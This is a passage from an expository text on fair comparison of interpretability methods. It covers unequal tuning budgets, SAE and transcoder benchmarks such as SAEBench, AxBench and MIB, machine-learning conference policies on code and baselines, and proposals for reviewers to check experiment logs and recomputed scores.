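Even with working code for every method, a comparison can be unfair if the author tunes one method more than another. Suppose two equally good methods each score 0.70 on average across reasonable hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (these figures are invented). The author tries 20 settings of the new method and reports the best, but runs the other method only once.

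If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The new method then scores about 0.737 and the rival 0.700, a gap of 0.037 with no real difference between the methods. The new method also scores higher 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to the new method.

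| Settings tried for the new method | Average lead over one run of the rival | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.023 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.031 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.037 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 99% |

The first few settings matter most. Going from one setting to five raises the chance of winning more than going from five to 100 does, and it raises the average lead by nearly as much.

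The fix depends on why the scores vary. Suppose half of the variance comes from real differences between settings and half from luck, such as the random seed and the choice of test examples. If the author reruns the winning setting with a new seed on new examples, its lead shrinks on average from 0.037 to about 0.019, because the rerun removes the half that came from luck. The other half remains because the author did find a better setting, but the rival method may also have a better setting that nobody looked for.

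A fair comparison needs equal tuning budgets and held-out selection, which means choosing the setting on one set of examples and reporting the score on another. Retraining with a new seed also matters, because a model from a lucky training run will do well on new examples too.

An equal tuning budget can mean the same number of settings or the same amount of computation. Trying 20 settings of a gradient map takes minutes, but 20 runs of the cross-layer transcoder in the CLT-Forge example would take 2,720 processor-hours. Giving both methods the same number of settings may therefore require too much computation, while giving them the same amount of computation leaves the transcoder almost untuned. The author should report the number of settings, the computation used and the score of every setting, not just the best, so that readers can estimate what each method would have achieved with a smaller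 budget.

Adjusting a method by hand after looking at its results is also a form of tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen did this over a few rounds, changing the settings of their procedure for labelling SAE features. They used one layer and seven online forums for these adjustments and held out a second layer and four other forums, so the results on the second layer are better evidence that the procedure works in general.

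### Comparing methods within one codebase

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training all the methods in the same codebase. Two papers from 2026 do this for SAEs and transcoders.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared SAEs with transcoders inside FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. At each of six places in the model, they trained three SAEs and three transcoders with the same architecture, data and training schedule. Only the task differed, with the SAEs reconstructing an MLP layer's output from that output and the transcoders predicting it from the layer's input.

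Either method can lower its reconstruction error by using more features, so the comparison needs a curve of error against L0, which came from training three models of each kind with different sparsity penalties. At matched L0, the transcoders' error was similar to the SAEs' or slightly lower in all six places. With only three models per curve, the small differences could be due to chance.

Another experiment by Mazur and colleagues shows how comparing two versions at a single point can mislead. FLUX produces an image in several steps, and the team tested whether a transcoder benefits from knowing the current step. In one layer, the version with this information had a lower error than the version without it (0.283 against 0.306), but it also had more active features (138 against 126). The two versions' curves of error against active features coincided.

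*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a small language model whose features are known. Each of the model's MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, only eight of which can be active at a time, so the layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The SAE and the transcoder had identical hyperparameters and 8,192 features each, with eight active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

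They then repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules, using three seeds each time. The transcoder scored higher in every configuration, for example 0.661 against 0.378 with 4 active features. The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation, though the model has only five layers and was trained on children's stories.

Methods trained with identical hyperparameters may not be equally well tuned. If the shared learning rate happens to suit transcoders better, both comparisons favour them. That is unlikely to explain the large gap in the small language model, but it could explain the slight advantage in FLUX.

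Researchers may need to equalise more than training. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. Suppressing the feature for red gave the requested colour in 56.2% of images across eight such prompts. Suppressing three more features, which Mazur and colleagues had chosen from an attribution graph, raised this to 82.1%.

Choosing three extra features with the graph seems to add 26 percentage points, but changing any four features might work better than changing one. The team therefore also tried a simpler rule, choosing the three features most often active together with the feature for red. This gave 76.7%, which was 5.4 points below the graph's result, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, changing the features chosen with the graph ruined the pictured object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

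### SAEBench and the price of a shared recipe

Benchmarks extend the single-codebase approach to a whole family of methods. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types in one open library, including the ReLU version that Anthropic described in its April 2024 update. They trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size, and aimed for six values of L0 from 20 to 640.

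SAE types that use a sparsity penalty can miss the target L0, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing new SAEs with baselines across a range of L0 from 20 to 200. In their own results, the types differed clearly below an L0 of 100 in how well they preserved the language model's predictions, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst, but most of the differences nearly vanished between 100 and 500. ReLU came first on one test, predicting a concept from a single feature, but only above an L0 of 200. An author who reports only one L0 could therefore choose the value that favors the new method.

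The disadvantage of a shared training recipe is that it may not be the one any method's inventors would use. SAEBench trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, although the open JumpReLU code then in use reportedly needed about two billion. The SAEBench team found that many metrics made most of their improvement in the first 50 million tokens, but it checked only TopK and ReLU SAEs. JumpReLU's scores may therefore understate what the method can do, even though every type of SAE had the same conditions.

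Many of the inventors who might object to such a row were on the SAEBench team. For five of the seven types, SAEBench shares at least one author with the paper that introduced the type. The exceptions are Anthropic's ReLU SAE and OpenAI's TopK SAE. Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote the papers on Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. This overlap makes a basic misunderstanding of those methods less likely, but it also gives the team a stake in the ranking, which Matryoshka led on five of eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Because the code and the trained SAEs are public, outsiders can test whether a different recipe changes the ranking.

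### AxBench and the objection to its SAE scores

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoided re-implementing SAEs by using Google DeepMind's released Gemma Scope collection. It compared these SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. Unlike SAEBench, it tuned each method separately. For steering, it tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that worked best on five instructions and scored it on another five.

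Even with official weights for the SAEs, someone still had to choose the feature for each concept and how to change it. The table shows how much these choices matter. Detection scores range from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, and steering scores from 0 to 2. Difference-in-means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
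|---|---|---|
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label, Anthropic's way of steering | not applicable | 0.088 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The same SAEs went from one of the worst detectors to nearly the best with a better choice of feature. A results table with a single row for "SAE" would not have shown this difference.

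The third row tests whether the shared recipe was unfair. For most methods, including SAEs, Wu and colleagues steered by adding a vector to the model's activations. Anthropic's method, clamping, fixes a feature's activation instead. It did worse on average, so the shared recipe helped the SAEs here. The gap varied by layer and model. In one case clamping scored 0.063 and the shared recipe 0.177, and in another they scored 0.120 and 0.140.

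The published objection came from Jørgensen and Hansen, who did not help train the SAEs. They also clamped features, but their scores were close to LoRA's. They state that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing AxBench's steering strength separately for every concept, so this can't explain the difference in scores.

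The choice of features is a better explanation. AxBench sampled 500 concepts from a public list of automatically generated feature labels, and Wu and colleagues admit that poor labels partly account for the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the best matches and favoured features that a separate score rated as likely to steer well, though removing that score made only a modest difference.

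The two results are compatible because AxBench measures how well SAEs steer towards a concept from an existing list of labels, while the later work measures how well the best-labelled features steer. The AxBench result is more relevant to a user who needs one particular concept, since there may be no feature that matches it well. Prompting outperformed SAE steering in both.

AxBench also includes ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It scored highest among the methods that steer by adding a vector. Wu and colleagues tuned the competing methods too, but benchmark designers know their own method best.

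### MIB and submissions from outside

A benchmark can also let the original authors run their own methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides tasks, data and scoring for interpretability methods that find a circuit and for those that find where a model represents a particular variable. Entrants can tune their method on a validation set and try it on a public test set. For the official score, they upload the circuit they found, or the function that turns activations into features, and the benchmark tests it on private examples. For one task, the private examples contain names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

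This arrangement suits methods without public code, because the benchmark can score a result without the program that produced it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition run this way, where combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well. The private test also removes much of the benefit of lucky tuning. It doesn't equalise effort, since one team may try five settings and another 500, and other researchers can't learn from a good score how to apply the method to a new model.

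Mueller and colleagues also try to keep the ranking of methods from depending on the choice of a single circuit size. Suppose method A recovers 90% of the model's behaviour with a tenth of its connections and 30% with a hundredth, while method B recovers 80% and 60%. Method A would rank higher at the larger size and method B at the smaller. MIB therefore measures each method at ten sizes and calculates the area under the curve of behaviour recovered against circuit size.

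This replaces one choice with another. In the printed formula, half the area comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections, and only a tenth from circuits with less than a tenth of them. Researchers usually want small circuits, so they should look at the whole curve as well as the total area.

### The warning from recommender systems

Research on recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees, had similar problems earlier. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) summarise a study of neural recommendation methods from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. In that study, conceptually simple baselines outperformed 11 of the 12 methods that could be reproduced.

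Evidently, a method could be reproducible and still lack its claimed advantage. Weak or badly tuned baselines in the original papers would produce this pattern, because each new method would beat the versions of its rivals tested in its own paper. The result covers only the 12 methods that the study could reproduce, so it is not direct evidence about the rest.

Bekavac and Mayer report that Hidasi and Czapp got materially different results depending on which third-party implementation of a baseline they used. A method can therefore appear to beat a baseline only because its author unknowingly used a flawed implementation of that baseline.

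Results from interpretability benchmarks are similar, though less extreme. In MIB, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. In AxBench, difference-in-means beat SAEs at both detection and steering. SAEs can still be useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. But a table that compares a new SAE only with older SAEs can't show whether any of them is worth using, and simple baselines are easy to include because they rarely depend on missing code.

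### Whether to exclude results without code

A stricter policy would rule out comparisons with any method published without code. The main argument for it is that an unreproducible record can block new work. Suppose a paper reports 0.90 without code, and everyone who rebuilds the method gets about 0.84. A new method that scores 0.87 is then better than anything other people can run, but a reviewer may still reject it for falling short of the record. The record may also be an unfair target, since it could come from a hand-picked checkpoint.

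Excluding methods without code from comparisons would also give authors a reason to release their code, since a method left out of other papers' results tables is probably cited less. But it might protect weak methods, because their failures would go unnoticed if nobody tested them.

The most serious objection is that authors could use the rule to drop strong competing methods. About half of recent machine-learning papers have no available code, so a strict rule could exclude much of the competition. Authors could also bend the rule easily, because many repositories are incomplete and an author can always say that a program would not run. An author with six competing methods could re-implement the three weak ones and exclude the three strong ones for lack of code, and each decision would look reasonable on its own.

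A better compromise is to list these results separately, with the methods the author ran in the main part of the table and published numbers for the others in a second part. The author could then claim to have the best method among those tested, without claiming to beat the published record or hiding it. This works only if the published numbers come from a comparable test. An SAE score for a different language model at a different L0 is not comparable, so the author should leave that cell empty and explain why.

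Authors who list unreproduced methods separately can still be selective about which methods they try to rebuild. They can reduce this problem by choosing the rival methods before running the experiments, applying the same rule to all of them and reporting failed attempts. For instance, the rule might allow 40 hours of work and one email to the original authors for each method. Venues differ in what else reviewers may demand.

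### What each row should state

A table can combine copied numbers with results from re-implementations and official code if readers can tell them apart. The following details are enough for most interpretability methods. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Detail | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the number | Shows who could have influenced it | Re-implementation by the present authors |
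| Exact version | One name may cover several methods | ReLU SAE with the April 2024 loss |
| Code and weights | Lets others repeat the row | New code released; no official code |
| Subject model, layer and data | A copied number may come from another test | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 500 million tokens |
| Tuning | Reveals unequal budgets | 20 settings, 60 processor-hours, chosen on validation data |
| Repeated runs | Shows whether a gap exceeds chance | Mean of three seeds, standard deviation 0.01 |
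| Sparsity or circuit size | Prevents a win by using more features | L0 of 83, target 80 |
| Agreement with the original | Indicates whether the code is faithful | 0.66 under the original conditions; published 0.70 |
| Known departures | Separates the method from the shared recipe | Shorter training than in the original |

Most of these entries will be the same for several rows, so the author can put them in the caption and mark only the exceptions. The full list of settings and scores can go in an appendix.

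Hicsonmez and colleagues propose labeling a paper's experiment logs as consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, and using a similar scale for recomputed scores. Both default to "unavailable", so a paper still gets a label if its authors provide nothing. These labels would also work for single rows of a comparison table.

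## How reviewers weigh missing code and re-implementations

An author who leaves out a competing method, or tests a re-implementation of it, has to persuade reviewers that this was reasonable. At the large machine-learning conferences, several reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. The conferences' 2026 rules mostly make code optional, but they differ on which comparisons a reviewer can insist on.

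### Rules on releasing code

NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit code if a main contribution depends on an experimental result, but does not require it. Authors must fill in a checklist. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) includes its completed checklist with the conference's guidance.

One question on the checklist is whether the paper contains all the information needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not the code is provided. According to the guidance, reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably. Another question is whether the paper comes with code and data. A "No" is acceptable for this question, and reviewers must not reject a paper simply because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark.

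Authors who withhold code must therefore offer another reasonable way to reproduce the work. For a new algorithm, a clear description can be enough. For a new model, other researchers need either access to it or a way to rebuild it. Authors who work on closed models may restrict access, for instance to registered users, but outsiders should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results. An experiment on Claude's activations would have trouble meeting this standard because outsiders can't read those activations.

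Butler and colleagues answered "No" to the question about code. In their method, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no questions about a text and answers them, and a simple classifier uses the answers to predict the text's category. They point to their public datasets, full algorithm, hyperparameters and prompts, which should be enough to build a similar system. But the paper is inconsistent about the final list of questions for a credit-risk task. According to the text, the list kept two of the ten original questions, while the chart's label gives seven kept and three new. A reader would need the saved lists, or code that regenerates them, to find out which is right. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, so it doesn't show what reviewers for the main conference accept.

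Missing code can still lower a paper's score. On the NeurIPS overall scale of 1 to 6, the description of a 5 ("Accept") includes good to excellent reproducibility, and the description of a 2 ("Reject") lists inadequate reproducibility as a possible reason. A reviewer can therefore mark a paper down because its text is too vague to reproduce the work, but cannot reject it merely for having no code, and in practice the two complaints are hard to tell apart.

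NeurIPS has stricter rules for its separate track for evaluations and datasets. If a paper's main contribution is a reusable program, such as an evaluation toolkit, the code is required at submission, and reviewers must check that the link works and the program runs. Analytical or methodological papers may leave the code out but must justify this in writing. Reviewers then judge whether the paper has enough detail to assess its claims without the code, and may recommend rejection if it doesn't. A new benchmark for SAEs could fall under either rule, because code is mandatory for a "benchmarking platform" but only strongly encouraged for a benchmark design.

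Other venues vary:

- CVPR encourages authors to submit code, and reviewers may check it but don't have to. It is stricter about data, because authors cannot claim a private dataset as a contribution. It has no equivalent rule for a method with private code.
- ICLR tells reviewers to consider whether a paper is reproducible, but its reviewer guide has no rule about missing code.
- ICML takes reproducibility and easy availability of code into account in its decisions, but lets reviewers choose whether to look at supplementary material. Hicsonmez and colleagues call this combination somewhat ambiguous. ICML also publishes no supplementary files with the final version of a paper, so authors who want to refer to their code must supply an archival link.
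- ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-processing conferences, has a checklist that covers reproducibility and takes much of its content from the NeurIPS checklist of 2021.

These policies have not become much stricter since 2019. In *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy*, the organisers called code completely optional and expected to accept good papers without it if reviewers found the results credible. Some other computer science venues are stricter. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the database conference VLDB requires code, and the journal IPOL publishes papers and code together. The pattern-recognition conference ICPR awards a badge for reproducible work, but specially appointed reviewers assess only papers already accepted, so the badge can't affect the decision.

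Reviewers who do receive code can test it only in limited ways. NeurIPS warns that submitted programs may be unsafe and recommends running them in an isolated environment. It also forbids reviewers from giving the code to any language model it hasn't approved. The NeurIPS evaluations track bans AI agents from reviewing, and CVPR doesn't allow reviewers to share substantial content from a paper with a language model. Reviewers at these venues therefore can't simply ask a coding agent to rebuild a method overnight, even though this has become inexpensive.

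The restriction no longer applies after publication. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invites coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that conference. The results could help later researchers choose baselines, but they come too late to influence which papers ICML accepts.

### Rules on demanding comparisons

Authors may have left out a rival method because it is very new, because it never passed peer review or because it has no code. The conferences treat new and unreviewed work quite differently:

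| Venue (2026) | Very recent work | Work available only as a preprint |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Online after 1 March 2026: authors should compare where feasible, but reviewers can't reject a paper over the comparison | Same treatment as published work |
| ICLR | Published in the two months before the deadline: no comparison required | No comparison required, whatever its age |
| ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* | Public for less than two months before the deadline: no discussion required | The date it became public counts |
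| CVPR | Recent preprints: no comparison required | A missing comparison can't be the only reason for rejection |

The last column matters in interpretability because some of the best-known methods never went through a conference. Anthropic published its 2023 SAE, crosscoder and cross-layer transcoder on its own website. ICLR excuses authors from comparing their work with papers that have not passed peer review, so an author there could reasonably leave all three out. NeurIPS treats the same papers as ordinary prior work, so a reviewer there could consider their absence a serious gap.

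In 2024, CVPR's technical committee passed a rule for methods without code. Reviewers may ask for a comparison with published research that has no public code, data or trained models, but they must justify the request if they want to base a decision on it. The exceptions are methods that make only a minor change to something with available code, and subfields where people commonly re-implement methods from published details. In every case, the paper or its code must have been available well before the deadline.

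The NeurIPS handbook and the ICLR reviewer guide have no equivalent rule, so reviewers have to decide for themselves whether it is fair to ask for a re-implemented baseline.

The exceptions could cover much of interpretability. Anthropic's April 2024 SAE loss mainly changes the penalty term, so anyone with working SAE code could add it quickly. Researchers also routinely rebuild attribution methods and SAEs from papers, so a reviewer could argue that re-implementing them is common practice. The rule offers more protection to an author who would have to train a cross-layer transcoder, which takes far more computation. But CVPR does not specify whether third-party code counts as publicly available. A reviewer could point to several open libraries that can train cross-layer transcoders, even though Anthropic has not released its own training code.

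None of these rules covers how to judge whether a re-implemented baseline is faithful. The closest is the NeurIPS checklist, as printed by Butler and colleagues, which recommends that authors who release code include scripts for the baselines as well as the new method, and name any experiments the scripts omit. A reviewer who doubts a re-implemented baseline can also ask for its code during the review. NeurIPS normally forbids links in authors' responses, but it lets authors answer such a request by sending an anonymous link to the area chair.

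### Time to rebuild a baseline during review

Reviewers often ask for a missing comparison in their first review, which leaves authors little time to re-implement a method. CVPR gave authors one week in January 2026 to respond. The NeurIPS timetable for the main conference and evaluations track gave them five days in July, followed by a week of discussion. ICLR allowed about three weeks between the release of reviews and the end of discussion, and authors could revise their papers during that time.

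Gundersen and colleagues allowed 40 hours, roughly a working week, for each paper, and confirmed at least one experiment for only a third of the papers without public code. Coding agents now work much faster, but a reviewer who asks for a rebuilt baseline in a week should still expect many good-faith attempts to fail. Under this pressure, an author may also submit a barely tuned version of the competing method, which would be worse than leaving it out of the comparison.

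The conferences try to limit requests for extra experiments. CVPR reviewers shouldn't ask for substantial new experiments of the kind a major revision would need, or penalise a paper for lacking them. They may request small experiments that an academic group could run in the time available. ICLR allows additional experiments that test the existing results more thoroughly without significantly changing the paper. NeurIPS asks reviewers to explain what question a new experiment would answer and to remember that authors may have limited computing power. It also expects area chairs to tell authors which problems matter most. In its examples, authors should address a critical missing baseline but can ignore unreasonable requests for more experiments.

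By these standards, a reviewer at any of the conferences can reasonably ask for a gradient map as an extra baseline, because someone can implement and run it in an afternoon. Asking for a cross-layer transcoder is reasonable only if the paper's main claim depends on outperforming one. Even then, it would be better to ask the authors to narrow the claim, because a rushed training run would be weak evidence.

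### What reviewers do in practice

Rules reveal little about how reviewers behave. Hicsonmez and colleagues, drawing on their experience as researchers rather than on measurements, report that reviewers who open the code mostly browse it for details missing from the paper, and that reviewers sometimes give authors credit for promising to release code. Such promises are unreliable, and it is easy to find repositories from the big conferences that have said "code coming soon" for more than a year.

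They also report that, in their experience, reviewers increasingly reject simple methods for lacking technical novelty, even ones that outperform everything else. This encourages authors to propose needlessly complicated methods, which are harder to re-implement. If so, reviewers may be making the problem worse without ever looking at the code.

The usual statistic is the share of accepted papers that come with code, but it can't show whether code helps a paper get accepted unless the share among all submissions is also known. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) reports that about 75% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 came with code. Suppose a conference accepts 200 of 1,000 submissions, and 150 of the accepted papers have code, which is also 75%. If 750 of the submissions had code, the acceptance rate is 20% with or without it. If only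 500 had code, the rate is 30% with code and 10% without.

Even a real difference in acceptance rates would not prove that code caused it. As with citations, the groups that release code may differ from those that don't, and authors may be more willing to share code when they are confident in their results. A convincing study would have to compare papers of similar quality or randomize whether reviewers see that code is available.

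Published reviews are another possible source of evidence, but the sample is skewed. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every accepted paper, but those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Anyone counting requests for rebuilt baselines in these reviews would therefore miss many that led to a rejection.

A paper can pass review without code or training details. Wang and Wang's paper on the weighted contrast did, although they had acknowledged on the checklist that both were missing. The reviewers could not easily have discovered the wrong ε, but they could have noticed the faulty update equations, which were in the text.

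ICLR gives two reviews from earlier conferences as examples of good reviewing. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but one raises the kind of doubt that a reviewer might have about a re-implemented baseline. The reviewer leaned towards rejecting a paper whose new method beat DQN, a standard method, on two small control problems but not on the video game Pong. DQN's usual settings were well tuned for video games, so the reviewer suspected that DQN lost on the small problems only because the authors had not tuned it for them.

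The same reviewer called the comparison in one experiment invalid because every method used the same step size (learning rate), and the new method might work better at that value. A reviewer could raise the same objection to SAEBench's shared training recipe.

This reviewer also listed 11 questions about missing details in the experiments. At least five were about facts that training code would normally contain, including the reward and the starting values of the learned functions, but the reviewer never asked for the code. Reviewers can apparently consider missing details a serious fault in a paper without treating missing code as the problem.

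In the other example, the reviewer leaned towards acceptance but noted that the authors had tried several values of one setting without reporting how well each had worked. The reviewer offered to raise the score if the authors clarified this and other points. Publishing the results for each value would have addressed this point in advance. ICLR chose both reviews as models, so they show what the organisers want from reviewers, which may differ from what authors usually get.

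### Replication reports under review

A re-implementation can also be a separate paper. Since 2019, the ML Reproducibility Challenge has invited people to test the claims of papers from leading conferences. It received 173 submissions in its first year, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, compared with 1,427 accepted papers at NeurIPS. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has a similar track for reports that provide a public implementation of one of its earlier papers and test the results.

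Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, gives a rare account of how reviewers judge re-implementation reports. In a course at the University of Amsterdam, groups of three or four master's students spent a month re-implementing a recent paper on fairness, accountability, confidentiality or transparency, which includes methods for explaining a model's predictions. If the paper's code was already public, the students had to extend the method. The teachers picked papers with at least one public dataset and experiments that would run on a single processor.

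In the 2020–2021 academic year, 30 of the 32 groups submitted their reports to the challenge, encouraged by a 5% boost to their grades. Reviewers accepted nine, which made up almost 40% of the 23 reports accepted in total. This suggests that the students' work was competitive, although we would need the total number of submissions to compare their 30% acceptance rate with everyone else's.

Reviewers valued new code. One called a re-implementation from scratch "a strong contribution". Others praised reports that exposed weaknesses in the original paper, explained how its experiments actually worked or suggested hypotheses for future research. Most groups went beyond repeating the original experiments. Their teaching assistants had encouraged them to try new datasets and hyperparameters, or to remove parts of the method and see what changed.

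In most of the rejected reports, the students had either reproduced only a fraction of the original work or offered no new insight. Some reports also had flaws in their experiments. One reviewer complained that a team had failed to reproduce the original results and had not made clear whether the cause was a different set-up or an error in the code. Another wanted to know why some results were so far from the published ones and had expected the team to investigate further.

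This evidence is thin, because Lučić helped run the course and chose which comments to quote, and the quotations don't show which reports the reviewers accepted. Students also had to be able to replicate the papers within a month, so methods that need weeks of training are missing. Still, the complaint about a failed replication is fair and would apply equally to a professional team.

The demand for new insight is harder to defend. Suppose a team rebuilds an SAE exactly as described, obtains the published scores and has nothing else to add. This result is very useful to someone who wants to use that SAE as a baseline, because it confirms that the description is complete. But a reviewer may find the report too uninteresting to publish. If many reviewers do, the published record will be short of plain successes as well as unexplained failures, so nobody will be able to estimate from it how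 often re-implementation works.

### What makes a failed replication persuasive

Authors can submit a paper to the main NeurIPS conference as a "negative result", but a failed experiment alone is not enough. They must support the result with deeper analysis, such as a proof or careful experiments based on a clear hypothesis. The result must also contradict something researchers widely believe and change how they think about an important question. Authors don't have to offer a solution.

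Few failed re-implementations meet all these conditions. Finding that a little-known attribution method doesn't work as described may save several people a month of effort, but it doesn't overturn a popular belief. The evaluations track may suit such work better. NeurIPS lists replication studies among the contributions it wants there and asks whether a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled", but doesn't require it to be surprising. However, the category is for replications and audits of evaluations, so someone who rebuilt a single method would probably have to present the work as a test of the original evaluation.

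Minder and colleagues' work on crosscoders is a good example of a negative finding that meets the higher standard. They overturned a common interpretation of chat-only features, explained how the training loss could create such features, and supported the explanation with a second crosscoder that largely avoided the problem. Readers therefore don't have to wonder whether a bug in their code caused the result.

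The null result on concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B is much less persuasive, because it lacks a full positive control. The reviewer's complaint about the student report would apply here too, since either a poor choice of layer or a fault in the code could produce the same result.

An explanation of a discrepancy is most persuasive when readers can see the discrepancy appear and disappear as one setting changes. In the acronym study, changing the number of examples accounted for the difference. Eriksson and colleagues published results with both the wrong ε and the correct one, so readers could see the effect of the error. A team that can turn its own result into the published one by changing a single setting has found the cause of the discrepancy, as well as shown that its code is probably right.

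The cause cannot always be identified. The team that rebuilt LICO tried several remedies without finding it. Reviewers should not expect such a team to find the cause, because the missing information may exist only on the original authors' computers. It is fairer to ask whether the team has ruled out likely errors of its own and limited its conclusion accordingly.

Result-blind review could also make the process fairer. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a two-stage version in which reviewers first see a paper without its results or conclusions, then receive the full paper. Reviewers of a replication would have to decide whether the planned checks were good enough before learning whether the method had worked. They would then find it harder to dismiss a success as uninteresting or blame a failure on incompetence. Result-blind review would not help with papers whose main value is explaining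 an unexpected result.

### Checking logs and scores instead of code

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will soon require code, so in September 2026 they proposed that reviewers check two things that authors can share more easily: the logs of their experiments and the calculation of their scores. The process would work as follows:

1. With the paper, authors submit logs, saved outputs and evaluation code for the experiments behind their main claims.
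2. Reviewers comment on whether this material agrees with the paper and give it a formal rating. A conference can assign the task to one reviewer per paper.
3. The area chair summarises the assessment, and the conference's program chairs set the final rating.
4. Before publication, authors of accepted papers either link to their code or declare it proprietary or unmaintained. A reviewer checks that any link leads to real software.
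5. The conference publishes the ratings and the material, and authors of later papers can separate verified results from the rest in their tables.

Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if their data are private or their output files are too large, and reviewers would assess the reason. A conference could introduce the log check first and the score check later. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest starting with a trial at a smaller event such as a workshop.

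The logs would include the dataset and model sizes, the amount of computation, the training settings and the loss over time. A reviewer could then check whether the numbers are consistent. For example, Bricken and colleagues report training their SAE for a million steps in batches of 8,192 activation vectors. That is 8.2 billion vectors, which matches their stated total of about 8 billion. If a log showed two million steps, the SAE would have been trained on twice as much data as they reported.

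For the score check, authors would provide the model's saved outputs, the correct answers and the evaluation code, preferably in an online notebook so reviewers don't have to install anything. This could work for an SAE's reconstruction error. With activation vectors of 2,048 numbers at two bytes each, the originals and reconstructions for 10,000 tokens take up about 82 MB, which is within NeurIPS's 100 MB limit for supplementary files. However, reviewers would be checking only a sample of the data.

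### What the checks would miss

Hicsonmez and colleagues timed reviewers only on the score check, not on reading the logs. The five reviewers took about 5 minutes on average for the short script and 45 to 60 minutes for the longer one, which contained a custom metric. The test measured only speed, so it does not show whether reviewers would notice an error. A better test would hide faults in some of the notebooks and count how many the reviewers found.

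Several faults from interpretability research show what the two checks could and couldn't detect:

| Fault | Experiment logs | Recalculated scores |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE trained on more data than stated | Detectable from the steps and batch size | Not detectable |
| A correlation calculated on only 20 examples | Probably not detectable | Detectable from the saved outputs or the script |
| ε reported as 0.001 instead of 0.003 | Detectable only if the authors logged ε | Detectable only if they saved the altered images |
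| 20 settings tried for the new method and one for its rival | Detectable only if the authors submit every run | Not detectable |
| Crosscoder features that only look specific to one model | Not detectable | Not detectable |

For anyone comparing methods, the proposal's most important gap is that it doesn't detect unequal tuning. Authors would submit logs of the experiments they report, but not of earlier attempts. An author could tune the new method 20 times, submit the log of its best run with the log of a single run of the rival method, and receive the highest rating for consistency. Conferences could close much of this gap by also asking for a list of all runs, but they would have to trust authors to make it complete.

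Deliberate fraud would also remain possible. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the saved outputs. A fake loss curve takes only a few lines of code. Reviewers also could not reliably use the logs to detect manipulated data, or a program that recognises test examples by their labels and returns stored answers. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that the checks would still make cheating a little harder and less excusable if discovered, and would catch honest mistakes in calculating and copying numbers. Catching mistakes is probably the larger benefit, since an author who has to prepare a working notebook may find them before a reviewer does.

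The extra work is a serious objection. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so checking one script per accepted paper would take about 440 hours at 5 minutes each, or 5,290 hours at an hour each. Reviewers would also have to check the many papers the conference later rejects. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider the extra work acceptable because it is much less than reviewing a whole paper. Conferences could reduce it by checking scores only for papers likely to be accepted.

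Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Drummond, who argues that reproducibility is not essential to science and that compulsory code would reduce acceptance to narrow technical criteria. The proposal avoids part of this objection because it doesn't make code compulsory. But a public rating could have a similar effect if reviewers started to count "unavailable" against a paper with good ideas.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also expect logs to raise hardly any privacy, licensing or security problems, which seems too optimistic for research on closed models. An SAE has roughly 2 × (number of features) × (length of the activation vector) parameters. If a company has published the number of features and the log includes the number of parameters, anyone can calculate the length of the closed model's activation vectors, which the company may want to keep secret. The company could leave the parameter count out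 of the log or ask for an exemption, but the check would then be weakest for the experiments that outsiders are least able to repeat.
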